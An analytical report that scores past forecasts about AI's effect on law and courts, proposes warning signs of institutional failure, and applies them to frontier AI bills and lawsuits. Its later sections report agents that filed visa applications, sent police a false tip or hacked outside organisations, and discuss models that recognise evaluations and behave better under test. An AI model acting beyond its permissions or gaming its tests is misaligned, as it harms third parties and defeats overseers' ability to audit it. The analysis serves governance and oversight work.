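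People who repeated the figures often dropped that caution. Stanford Law School's *Will Tech Steal Judge Jobs?* (2015) reports a talk by Joshua Lenon of the legal software company Clio, who said that lawyers had a 3.5% chance of losing their jobs to computers and judges a 40.1% chance of being replaced by AI. These retold figures can be scored if they are treated as forecasts that an occupation would disappear by 2023.

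| Occupation | Hand label | Model's probability | Brier score, as none had disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegals | Automatable | 94% | 0.88 |
| Judicial law clerks | Automatable | 41% | 0.17 |
| Judges | Not automatable | 40% | 0.16 |
| Lawyers | Not automatable | 3.5% | 0.001 |

The average score is 0.30, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. Paralegal employment did much better than the retold forecast implied, rising from about 277,000 jobs in 2012 to about 366,000 in 2023, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

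*The Future of Employment* (2013) estimated which jobs technology could automate, perhaps within a decade or two, so its forecast period runs to 2033. Its 94% probability for paralegals looks more reasonable now that language models can draft documents and summarise cases, but its 3.5% for lawyers looks less so, since lawyers also do a lot of drafting. Some of its estimates also seem inconsistent. It gave administrative law judges a 64% probability but arbitrators, mediators and conciliators 6%, though both groups deal with disputes. American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* notes that the model put law clerks in the medium-risk group although the researchers had labelled them automatable.

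Remus and Levy (2017) responded to forecasts like these in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* with data on how lawyers spend their time. They sorted the hours on law firms' invoices to corporate clients into 13 tasks and judged how much of each task software could take over.

| Likely effect of software | Examples | Share of hours at the largest firms | Assumed cut in those hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Reviewing documents before trial | 4% | 85% |
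| Moderate | Legal research, drafting standard documents | 40% | 19% |
| Light | Legal writing, negotiation, court appearances | 56% | 5% |

They estimated that together these cuts would reduce lawyers' hours by 13%, or 2.5% a year if firms took five years to adopt the software. They assumed that the amount of legal work would stay the same. It didn't, so the growth in lawyers' jobs since then doesn't refute the estimate. That growth does support their view that the headlines about mass replacement were overstated.

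Remus and Levy's main mistake was putting legal writing among the tasks they expected automation to affect only lightly. Writing took up 11.4% of hours at the largest firms, so moving it to the strongly affected group would have raised their estimate from 13% to about 22%. They had warned that their method might underestimate radical innovation, and language models were such an innovation. They also suggested that opposing sides in a dispute might spend the time they saved on fighting harder. The extra docket entries in federal cases where both sides have lawyers fit that forecast.

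In March 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate 44% of legal tasks in the United States, compared with about 25% of tasks across all jobs. The estimate is weak evidence about employment, since a paralegal who saves 44% of the time spent on each file can handle more files. Newspapers nevertheless often described it as a threat to 44% of legal jobs. AI may now be able to automate more than 44% of legal tasks.

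### The Estonian robot judge and the robot lawyer

On 25 March 2019, Wired's *Can AI Be A Fair Judge In Court?* claimed that Estonia's justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer to design a robot judge for small claims. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated the claim. Harvard International Review's *Your Honor, AI* went further, claiming that officials had already developed and piloted the software for claims under €7,000.

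In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (February 2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the Wired article misleading and said that no project to build a robot judge, "or even an ambition", had existed in the Estonian public sector. The ministry did plan to automate its payment order procedure, a simple process for collecting debts. This was a large change to the courts' work, since the procedure handled around half of Estonia's civil cases. The ministry was also using machine learning to transcribe hearings and remove names from rulings.

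Scoring the Estonian story as a forecast misses its main problem, which is that it misled people about the present. Anyone who took it as evidence that robot judges were close would have made worse forecasts afterward.

DoNotPay, an American company that sold legal templates, made a forecast with a deadline. On 5 January 2023 its founder, Joshua Browder, announced that its AI would argue a case in a traffic court in February, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *The rise of the robot lawyer* (2023). The AI was to feed lines to a person wearing an earbud, according to The Marshall Project's *The AI Lawyer is Here* (2024), but the company backed out before the end of January, citing legal threats. Someone who had given the event a 90% chance would have received a Brier score of 0.81, where 0 is best and 1 is worst.

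A year later, AI as Normal Technology's *Will AI transform law?* called expectations that AI would replace lawyers "extremely premature". This was right about lawyers, but it didn't cover people without lawyers, who soon began using chatbots in large numbers.

### Deepfakes in court

In *Deep Fakes* (2018), the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron predicted that deepfake tools would spread quickly to people without technical skills. They also predicted that liars would benefit as the public learned about fakes, an effect they named the "liar's dividend". Both predictions have largely come true, though Chesney and Citron didn't say when these changes would affect courts or how strongly.

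The first attempts to use the "liar's dividend" in court, by suggesting that real evidence might be fake, failed. In 2022 the lawyer for Guy Reffitt, on trial over the attack on the US Capitol, suggested that some of the evidence might be a deepfake, but the jury convicted Reffitt. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk about its cars might be fake. The judge rejected the argument, which would have let any famous person avoid answering for their public statements.

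Riana Pfefferkorn argued in *"Deepfakes" in the Courtroom* (2020) that existing rules could deal with fakes. So far, that looks like the better forecast for federal trials, where few of the judges surveyed this year had faced a deepfake challenge. It may do less well in family courts. Her forecast and the forecast that liars would gain from doubt could both be right, because a court can cope with the few fakes it sees while liars gain from doubt elsewhere.

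### Warnings of robot-written lawsuits

The lawyer and technologist Keith Porcaro made the clearest early forecast about court capacity in *Wired* in the summer of 2023. He warned of a wave of debt claims, and thought that if AI helped ordinary people fight back, the extra disputes could bring courts to a halt. The Marshall Project quotes his view that nearly every use of language models in courts "becomes a volume problem".

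Brookings' *How AI will revolutionize the practice of law*, from the same year, predicted that some people would flood courts in several places with frivolous AI-written lawsuits, hoping that enough defendants would settle quickly to make it profitable. The extra federal cases came mostly from people representing themselves in areas such as civil rights, and there is little sign of the organised scheme Brookings described. The incentive to settle is real, however, since Australian employers complain of paying to settle weak dismissal claims.

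Both warnings correctly predicted that volume would rise. Self-represented people's share of federal civil cases began to climb within about a year, but neither warning included a date or an amount, so they can't be credited with predicting the speed of the rise. Sir Geoffrey Vos's forecast of a vastly larger caseload also lacked a date and an amount.

In his report on the federal courts, dated 31 December 2023, Chief Justice John Roberts predicted that human judges would "be around for a while" and, "with equal confidence", that AI would significantly affect judicial work, particularly in trial courts. A machine can call whether a tennis serve is in or out, he wrote, but legal decisions often involve grey areas (Fortune, 2024). His prediction about trial courts has come true, in the sense that judges now deal with AI-written complaints and invented citations, and two of them withdrew rulings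 that their staff had drafted with AI. But he gave no end date for "a while", and "significantly" could describe almost any change.

Troy Lowry made a bolder forecast in *Law Will Be Unrecognizable in Five Years Due to AI Disruption*, written at the start of 2024 for the Law School Admission Council, which runs the main US law school entrance test. His deadline is therefore the start of 2029, but he also made predictions that readers could check sooner.

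| Due | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A chatbot service collects a person's case details and records, estimates the chance of success and sells the best cases to lawyers | Firms bought AI tools for screening new clients, but the full service doesn't seem to have appeared |
| 2025 | The AI accepts many cases automatically, subject to a final human review | Apparently not |
| No date | Court filings increase | Right for US federal courts |
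| 2029 | Law is "unrecognizable" | Open, and nobody can say what would count |

Lowry listed reasons why the plan might fail, including unreliable models and privacy rules, and said he didn't want it to succeed. His least dramatic prediction, that filings would rise, did best. He expected the rise because AI could quickly put together a strong-sounding case, predict its outcome and work out where to bring it. The ability to put together such cases quickly seems to have mattered most so far, whether or not the cases had merit.

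### Predicting what courts will decide

Forecasting platforms collect probabilities, which can be scored with the Brier score. AI copyright suits have so far produced few forecasts that can be scored, although they seem suitable because a court should eventually name a winner. The New York Times's case against OpenAI, for example, has been pending since December 2023, and forecasts of who will win can't be scored until it ends.

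*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows the other difficulty, which is that a forecast's score can depend on how the question was worded. Anthropic won on training, lost on the pirated library and then settled without a trial. If a forecaster had given Anthropic a 60% chance of losing in 2024, the Brier score would be 0.16 if that outcome counts as a loss and 0.36 if it doesn't. A question that required a final judgment on infringement might be void. It would have been better to ask separate questions about the training ruling, the library ruling and a settlement.

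Researchers have a longer record of predicting rulings in ordinary cases. Theodore Ruger and colleagues compared a simple statistical model with a panel of legal experts, both of which predicted cases from the US Supreme Court's 2002 term before they were decided. The model got 75% right and the experts 59%. The model used only a few general facts about each case, such as which lower court it came from, while the experts could consider the law.

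Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman (2017) built a more general model and tested it on almost two centuries of Supreme Court decisions, using only information available before each decision. It predicted 70.2% of outcomes and 71.9% of individual justices' votes. Guessing the usual result, reversal, is also often correct, because the Court takes many cases in order to overturn them. Over the last century of data, the model beat a well-tuned version of that guess by nearly five percentage points.

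Some studies make prediction look easier than it is. A 2016 study by Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues reported 79% accuracy in predicting decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, but the software was given summaries of the facts from the Court's own judgments, written by people who already knew who had won. In 2020, Masha Medvedeva and colleagues found that their accuracy fell from 75% to between 58% and 68% when they trained software on older cases and tested it on later ones. In 2023, Medvedeva and Pauline McBride reviewed more than 150 papers on predicting judgments and concluded that only about 7% actually predicted them.

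In June 2024 the Supreme Court lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus the briefs in 37 cases from that term and asked it to decide them. It agreed with the Court in 27, or 73%. The Court had overturned lower courts in roughly 70% of its recent cases, so guessing "overturned" every time would probably have done about as well. Unikowsky also asked the model how it would rule, not how it expected the justices to rule. Newer models are much stronger, but a fair test needs cases decided after a model's training, since otherwise it may remember the answer.

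Lord Thomas, then the most senior judge in England and Wales, speculated in the mid-2010s that AI would soon beat QCs, the country's senior barristers, at predicting the outcomes of cases. Summan, in *Legal tech gurus predict imminent changes for lawyers*, expected many people to scoff at the idea. But Ruger's model had beaten American experts at such predictions more than a decade earlier, at least for one unusual court.

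None of this helps much in forecasting which institution will break. A model can learn from thousands of past rulings by the same court, but there is no similar record of legal institutions that AI has broken.

### Whether the errors have a pattern

The record only partly supports the idea that forecasters reliably foresee the kind of strain AI will put on legal institutions and misjudge only its timing. If that were fully true, readers could keep the warning and adjust the date.

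| Forecast | Kind of change | Timing | Whose use of AI or other technology it emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susskind, 1996 | Mostly right | Too early by about five years, in his view | Lawyers serving the public |
| Remus and Levy, 2017 | Right about jobs, wrong about writing | Too late on writing | Law firms |
| Chesney and Citron, 2018 | Right | No date | Anyone wanting to deceive |
| DoNotPay, 2023 | Wrong | Too early | Traffic defendants |
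| Porcaro, 2023 | Right about volume | No date | Debt collectors, then ordinary people |
| Brookings, 2023 | Right about volume | No date | Law firms and serial plaintiffs |
| Lowry, 2024 | Right about filings | Too early on automatic acceptance | Lawyers buying cases |

The dated forecasts, most of them about lawyers' work, missed in both directions, so no single adjustment would have fixed them. The warnings about courts and evidence had no dates, so nobody can say whether their timing was wrong. The delay between warning and event also varied widely. Federal self-represented filings rose within about a year of Porcaro's warning, but the deepfake video in the *Mendones* case came seven years after Chesney and Citron's paper.

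There is better evidence that forecasters missed who would take up AI first. Most of them focused on lawyers. The Marshall Project cites a survey from around the start of 2024 in which 41 of 100 large law firms said they used generative AI. By 2026, in Santa Clara County, signs of AI were more than twice as common in complaints from people without lawyers as in those from lawyers. Data from one county isn't enough to settle the point.

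Part of the reason is where forecasters got their data. Remus and Levy used corporate clients' legal bills, which can't include anyone who went without a lawyer. They knew about legal templates sold to the public, but didn't count the templates' effect separately because nobody could tell whether the buyers would otherwise have hired a lawyer. Researchers now face the same question about chatbot users.

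Susskind's forecast of a latent legal market came closest, though he expected lawyers to build the services that reached it. In a 2011 review, Newton also noted that people might look things up for themselves in personal matters, such as wills and consumer complaints, even if business clients didn't.

### Which forecasts people remember

These forecasts are famous, so they are not a random sample. Susskind's prediction about email appears in Heilman (2013), in *Change is about to shift into overdrive in law*, in Binary Law's *Susskind 2.0*, and in most other accounts of his career, but his prediction about televisions rarely does. If 200 people each make a forecast with a 5% chance of coming true, about ten will be right, and those ten are the most likely to become known for their forecasts.

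People also remember spectacularly wrong forecasts, because they make good stories. They forget dull ones, such as a prediction that a court's caseload next year will be about the same as this year's, though these would often have scored well. A reader who knows only the memorable forecasts will probably overestimate how bold experts are and how often they are brilliant or foolish.

The people who assessed these forecasts also had interests. Susskind assessed his own, although he said he was cautious about it. Nelson and Simek wrote that they looked back "fondly". Newton, the strictest assessor, earned a living from the traditional legal advice that Susskind expected to shrink.

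A fairer test would use a source that publishes predictions every year, such as the January issues of a few legal magazines. Researchers could collect every prediction about technology from 2013 to 2023, remove the authors' names, and have two people independently score each one for direction, timing and size. They should also report how many predictions were too vague to score. Judging by the famous ones, that could be more than half.

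## Warning signs, and which of them matter for governing advanced AI

Most of the famous forecasts lacked dates, and no list exists of legal institutions that AI has already broken. Forecasters can instead watch for warning signs, measurable quantities that tend to change before an institution fails. For each sign, they need to choose a data source that anyone can check, set a threshold in advance, and consider what else could cause the same change.

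### Eight signs and how to measure them

| Sign | Data source | Threshold | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed time standards | Annual reports of courts and tribunals | Two missed years in a row, with more cases on hand each year | Staff are clearing old files |
| Early dismissals | Court dockets | The share of cases ending before the defendant answers rises 10 points in two years | Judges are correctly rejecting more weak claims |
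| Default judgments | Court records and a hand check of a sample | One sampled judgment in ten has the wrong person or amount | One careless company causes most of the errors |
| Conflicting rulings | Published appeal opinions | Two appeal courts disagree on similar facts for three years | The facts differ in a way that matters |
| Unenforced rules | Enforcement records and undercover checks | Checks find violations at most firms, and the regulator has acted against none in two years | The rule is new and firms are still adjusting |
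| Flight to private arbitration | Arbitration companies' case counts and court filings | Business cases in court fall by a fifth in three years while arbitrations rise | Companies changed their standard contracts for other reasons |
| Withdrawal of insurance | Insurers' filings with state regulators | Most new general policies exclude AI, and no insurer sells separate cover | Insurers lack the data to set a price |
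| Repeated postponement of laws | Official journals and statute books | Lawmakers delay the same duty twice | The technical standards aren't ready |

These thresholds are starting points that nobody has tested against real failures. They are high enough that one bad year shouldn't trigger them. The Fair Work Commission, for example, would cross its threshold only if it missed its time standard two years in a row while its backlog grew.

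The error rate among default judgments is a more useful warning sign than the default rate, but measuring it requires checking judgments by hand. Curl and colleagues noted that more than 70% of defendants in US debt cases already lose by default, so the default rate has limited room to rise, and many of those defendants do owe the money. If a researcher checked 200 judgments and found errors in 20, the true error rate would probably lie between 6% and 15%.

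It is also hard to tell from a regulator's own records whether a rule is going unenforced, because a regulator that brings no cases may have no violations to punish or may not be looking for them. Somebody has to check separately, as Pennsylvania's investigator did when he described his low mood to a chatbot that claimed to be a psychiatrist. A state could repeat that conversation on a fixed list of sites every six months and publish the results.

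Arbitration is private, so there is little data on it. California requires arbitration companies to publish basic facts about their consumer cases, but most places have no such rule. A fall in court filings is therefore easier to see than the rise in arbitration that might explain it.

A single postponement is a weak warning sign. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the Illinois Department of Human Rights in June 2026 postponed a public hearing on proposed rules about AI notices and gave no new date. The department said it wanted to keep working with other agencies, which may well lead to better rules. A second delay with the same explanation would be more worrying.

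### Early signs and late ones

The earliest warning signs tend to be insurers' exclusions and postponed laws. Insurers set next year's coverage by predicting future claims, and legislatures usually delay a duty before anyone has to comply with it. Arbitration clauses can also change early, since a company that expects slow courts in 2029 can add a clause to its contracts in 2026, years before any arbitration takes place.

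Early dismissals rise within months of a surge in weak claims, because a judge can dismiss a hopeless complaint quickly. Time standards respond more slowly, because delays took more than a year to build up in the queue model of a busy court, and the Commission's standard counts only finished matters. The number of pending cases shows the same problem earlier.

Errors in default judgments come too late to be much of a warning, since each one means the court has already failed someone. Widespread violation of an unenforced rule is also a late sign, because violation on that scale already counts as failure. Conflicting appeal rulings take years to appear, though disagreement between trial judges gives some earlier warning.

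Early warning signs are less reliable than later ones. An insurer can become cautious or a legislature slow for many reasons other than coming failure, but little besides failure explains a court ruling against the wrong people for years. A forecaster therefore has to rely on doubtful signs or wait until it is too late to act.

### How much a sign should change a forecast

Suppose that 10% of institutions of some kind fail within five years, and that a sign appears in 80% of those that fail and 20% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 institutions, 100 will fail and 80 of them will show the sign. Of the 900 that survive, 180 will also show it. The sign therefore flags 260 institutions, of which 80 will fail:

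80 ÷ (80 + 180) ≈ 31%

A warning sign that catches four out of five failures can be wrong about more than two-thirds of the institutions it flags, because healthy institutions far outnumber failing ones. The sign is still useful. It raises the estimated risk of failure from 10% to 31% for an institution that has it, and the risk for an institution without it falls to under 3% (20 out of 740).

The result depends heavily on how common failure is. If only 1% of institutions fail, the same sign flags 8 that will fail and 198 that won't, so about 4% of those it flags will fail. If a higher threshold meant the sign appeared in 50% of failures and 5% of other institutions, about 53% of the institutions it flagged would fail at the original failure rate, but it would miss half the failures.

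A second sign adds a lot of information if it is independent of the first. With the original figures, 64 failing institutions and 36 healthy ones would show both signs, so an institution with both would have a 64% chance of failing. But the signs in the table are often related. For example, a surge of weak claims can raise early dismissals and also make a tribunal miss its time standard. If, among institutions with the first sign, 90% of the failing ones and 60% of the healthy ones also had the second, the chance of failing would be only 40%.

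The 80% and 20% are invented. To estimate real figures, researchers could take the courts that the European Court of Human Rights has found to have structural delays, add similar courts without such a finding, and record which warning signs each one showed five years earlier. They would need to record the signs without knowing which courts had the finding, because it is easy to find warnings in the history of something that failed.

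A 31% risk is enough to justify an extra audit or two temporary judges, but probably not replacing a tribunal. With advanced AI, even a 4% risk could justify a cheap precaution, because a failure might do enormous harm.

### What rules for frontier AI rely on

Frontier models are the most capable AI models. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill, defines them as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it imposes its heavier duties only on the developers with the largest revenues and spending. There are few such companies, so the institutions that govern them face a small number of very large disputes. A backlog of dismissal claims or a rise in wrong debt judgments is serious for the people involved but has little bearing on whether anyone can stop a dangerous model.

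California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is the best-known frontier AI law. Under it, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have followed a similar approach. Several stronger proposals are before Congress, but none has become law.

| Proposal | Who checks the models | Who can stop one |
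|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | Private verifiers with a federal licence | The Commerce Secretary, by order |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by refusing approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Private evaluators that register with the Commerce Department | A judge, at the department's request |

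All four would need courts that can decide an urgent case, proof of what a model did, and competent people to examine it. The SAFE AI Act also relies on courts to make developers pay for harm.

### Courts that can hear an urgent case

On 12 November 2026 the advocacy group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, building artificial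 general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers, or can escape their developers' control.

A practice is "unlawful" under this statute if it breaks some other law, and no current law forbids building superintelligence. The hacking claim looks stronger because hacking is already a crime, but hacking laws generally punish people who act knowingly, and here a model may have acted without instructions. The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's shopping agent "a tool, not a person," which suggests those laws may be hard to apply to such an event.

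The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a doctrine that lets a court order someone to end a harm to the whole community without a specific statute against it. The doctrine can work on a large scale in California, where local governments used it to make paint companies pay to deal with lead paint in homes. But that case began in 2000 and ended in a settlement in 2019. It also concerned paint that was already in homes, while much of the harm in the nonprofits' complaint has not happened yet.

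No court had ruled on the complaint by mid-November, and one state trial judge seems unlikely to halt an entire industry. Narrower requests stand a better chance. Florida sued OpenAI in June under its law against deceptive trade practices, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values.

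After Florida filed its motion, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training of its strongest models until it added safeguards. Nobody has shown that the motion caused the pause. If it did, a lawsuit can affect a company well before a judge rules, which would make slow courts less of a problem than they appear.

The Amazon dispute suggests how fast an urgent commercial case normally moves. Amazon waited about four months for its order against Perplexity and lost it on appeal about five months later. A judge can act within days in a real emergency, but usually only to keep things as they are for a short time.

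The bills differ in who loses when a court is slow. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. The company could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal trial court in Washington, DC. If the court took four months to rule, as in Amazon's case, the two orders' combined 135 days would be nearly over. The company would bear the delay, and might have lost four months of sales to a mistaken order.

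Under Anthropic's draft bill, the public would instead bear the risk while a court decides. *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would ask a judge to block a release that poses an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Unless the judge issued a temporary order, the company could presumably release the model during the case. Neely expects the definition of "imminent" and the burden of proof to matter more than the death and damage thresholds. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. After this kind of criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

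The useful warning sign here is the time a court takes to rule on an urgent request. Researchers could measure it from the dockets of the federal trial court in Washington and set the threshold at a median above 45 days, because the FRONTIER Act's first order would last that long. A few complicated cases in which both sides asked for more time could cause a false alarm. The general caseload matters less because judges usually take emergencies first. It would matter more if people without lawyers began using chatbots to write large numbers of emergency requests, which chatbots can draft as easily as any other filing.

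### Proof of what a system did

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had tried to complete State Department visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The agent left fields blank, so the department never processed the applications, and the police flagged the tip as spam. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the authorities months after the events, which it seems to have found only when it searched back through its logs.

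The damage was slight, but anyone outside Anthropic would have had difficulty proving what had happened. The police had a false tip like any other, and the evidence that an AI agent had sent it was in the records of Anthropic, which would have been the defendant. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after 30 days, the evidence might have disappeared before anyone knew to ask for it. The stalled draft rules on machine-made evidence would help a judge decide how far to trust an analysis of such logs, but they wouldn't help if a company hadn't kept the logs.

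The White House responded by ordering frontier companies to immediately disclose any known incidents of this kind. A company can comply by reporting what it has already found, so the order does little about incidents that nobody has searched for. The time between an incident and its discovery would be a good warning sign, and frontier laws that require incident reports could also require companies to state it. A median of more than 30 days would be a reasonable threshold. A thorough search of old logs would cause a false alarm by turning up many old incidents at once, making a careful company look worse than a careless one.

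Tests are the other main kind of proof, and they work only if a model behaves in a test as it does in ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one randomly chosen transcript of each kind, the best model would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Newer models probably do better.

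A model might take a forbidden action in 2% of the tasks it treats as real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognised none of 1,000 tests, an auditor would see about 20 forbidden actions. If it recognised 90% of them, the auditor would see about 2 and report a rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate. The model would then pass if the law allowed a rate of 0.5%. Running 10,000 tests wouldn't help, because the auditor would only measure the same wrong rate more precisely.

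If an AI model can recognize when it is being tested, either side in a lawsuit can use that to dismiss test results. A company can argue that the model produced an alarming result because it noticed the scenario was artificial and played along, while a plaintiff can argue that the model has a clean record only because it noticed the tests and behaved well. This resembles the liar's dividend, in which people dismiss real recordings by claiming they are fake.

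Courts have already dealt with a machine that behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, and the company pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017. Prosecutors could blame people at Volkswagen because they had designed the software to cheat. A language model might learn to do the same in training without anyone intending it, and prosecutors would then have no obvious defendant to charge with fraud.

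The remedy that worked for cars would also help here. An auditor could compare a model's test results with logs of its behaviour in real use, or build tests from real tasks so that testing and real use are harder to tell apart. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow the comparison, because it gives verifiers access to unredacted records at any time. But its list of incidents that companies must report includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls only if this happens "outside a designed evaluation". That exception is sensible for tests meant to provoke deception, but it also means that a company needn't report deception it sees in a test under that heading, even though tests may be the only time anyone watches closely enough to notice it.

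### Competent auditors

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters reported the deadline in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the voluntary commitments in the White House accord of September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so each company will choose its auditor before anyone has settled the standards the auditor will presumably apply.

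Few people have done this work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one developer's proposals, points out that private assessors would have to start from scratch. It suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent, with only about five frontier companies to examine. The SAFE AI Act takes this approach. Ziosi also expects California to need more evaluators than it has.

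Payment is a more familiar problem. Anthropic's draft would allow companies to pay their own evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rules out paying extra for a good report, but an evaluator with five clients of equal size still loses a fifth of its income if one goes elsewhere. Credit rating agencies faced similar pressure before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

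The July version of the FRONTIER Act is meant to catch this by requiring the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. It also sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation of the verification rules. A company that ignored one rule for a year would owe at most $365 million. That is about 11% of a year's AI development spending for the smallest companies covered, which spend $10 billion over three years, and much less for the largest. The maximum penalty for breaking an emergency order would be ten times as high.

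The main warning sign to watch is whether auditors report serious problems. If they had examined all six companies for two years and reported none, while the companies themselves kept reporting incidents, the audits would probably have become a formality. The clean record would be a false alarm if auditors were warning companies privately and the companies were fixing the problems before the final report. Publishing the number of problems auditors raised in draft reports would show which was happening.

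### Liability that reaches the developer

Of the three bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act goes furthest on liability. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In the earlier example of the agent that deleted a client's invoices, the client could then recover damages from the company that built the model without having to find a careless person.

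The idea is close to strict liability, under which people pay for harm they cause even if they were careful. Kahn gives the example of a tiger, whose owner is liable in many places for any injuries it causes. A developer held to the same rule would have a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including precautions no court would have thought to require.

Kahn also reports that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies to compete with their own customers. A developer can't supervise what strangers do with a model that anyone can download, so it might stop publishing its models. A company that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to run the service itself. Victims also can't collect more from a developer than it owns, and insurers have begun to exclude AI risks, so the withdrawal of insurance is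 one of the few signs in the table that bear directly on catastrophic harm.

Other proposals have the same aim. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. But none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

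Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of it would take effect only 18 months later, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the delayed parts would start on 1 January 2029. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. Some delay is hard to avoid, because the government would have to write safety standards and hire evaluators who understand frontier models.

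The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market, so it may not cover an agent that escapes from an internal test and damages someone else's computers. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate over such incidents and the case for new liability rules now that the Commission has withdrawn the AI Liability Directive.

### What the EU's postponement shows

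The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. Companies were due to start complying in August 2026 for the first group and August 2027 for the second. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It delayed the first deadline by 16 months, with less than a week to go, and the second by 12 months.

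Each duty has been postponed once, which is below the threshold in the table. The delay also had an ordinary cause, because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. If the standards arrive in 2027 and the duties start on time, the delay will have been a false alarm. A further delay before December 2027 would suggest that the EU can't bring these duties into force at all.

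The postponement is even weaker evidence about advanced AI. The high-risk rules cover particular uses, while makers of large general-purpose models have separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the EU's AI Office has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations, though legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. For frontier models, the outcome of those requests is more informative than the dates when the rules on hiring software take effect. If two years pass without a published finding, that would suggest the rule is not being enforced, unless the companies have changed their practices in the meantime.

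### Whether agencies and treaties matter more than courts

The executive branch already holds much of the power over frontier models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says the Trump administration regularly prevents their release, using criteria it hasn't specified. The White House did not ask a judge before ordering companies to disclose incidents, and the three main bills would give the Commerce Department the power to stop a model. If officials can act within hours, the condition of the courts might seem to matter little.

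This objection is right about the first few days of an emergency. Nobody would want to wait for a San Francisco judge if a model were helping someone make a biological weapon. The objection also implies that most of the strain described in earlier sections, such as longer queues for hearings, could get much worse without making frontier AI any harder to control.

Courts matter more once a company resists an order, because the agency would need a court to collect a penalty of $10 million a day, and companies challenge orders they dislike. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in 2024, federal judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so a judge would decide independently whether a risk was "imminent". If that took a year, a wrongly blocked company would lose a year, or a dangerous model might keep running while the order was paused.

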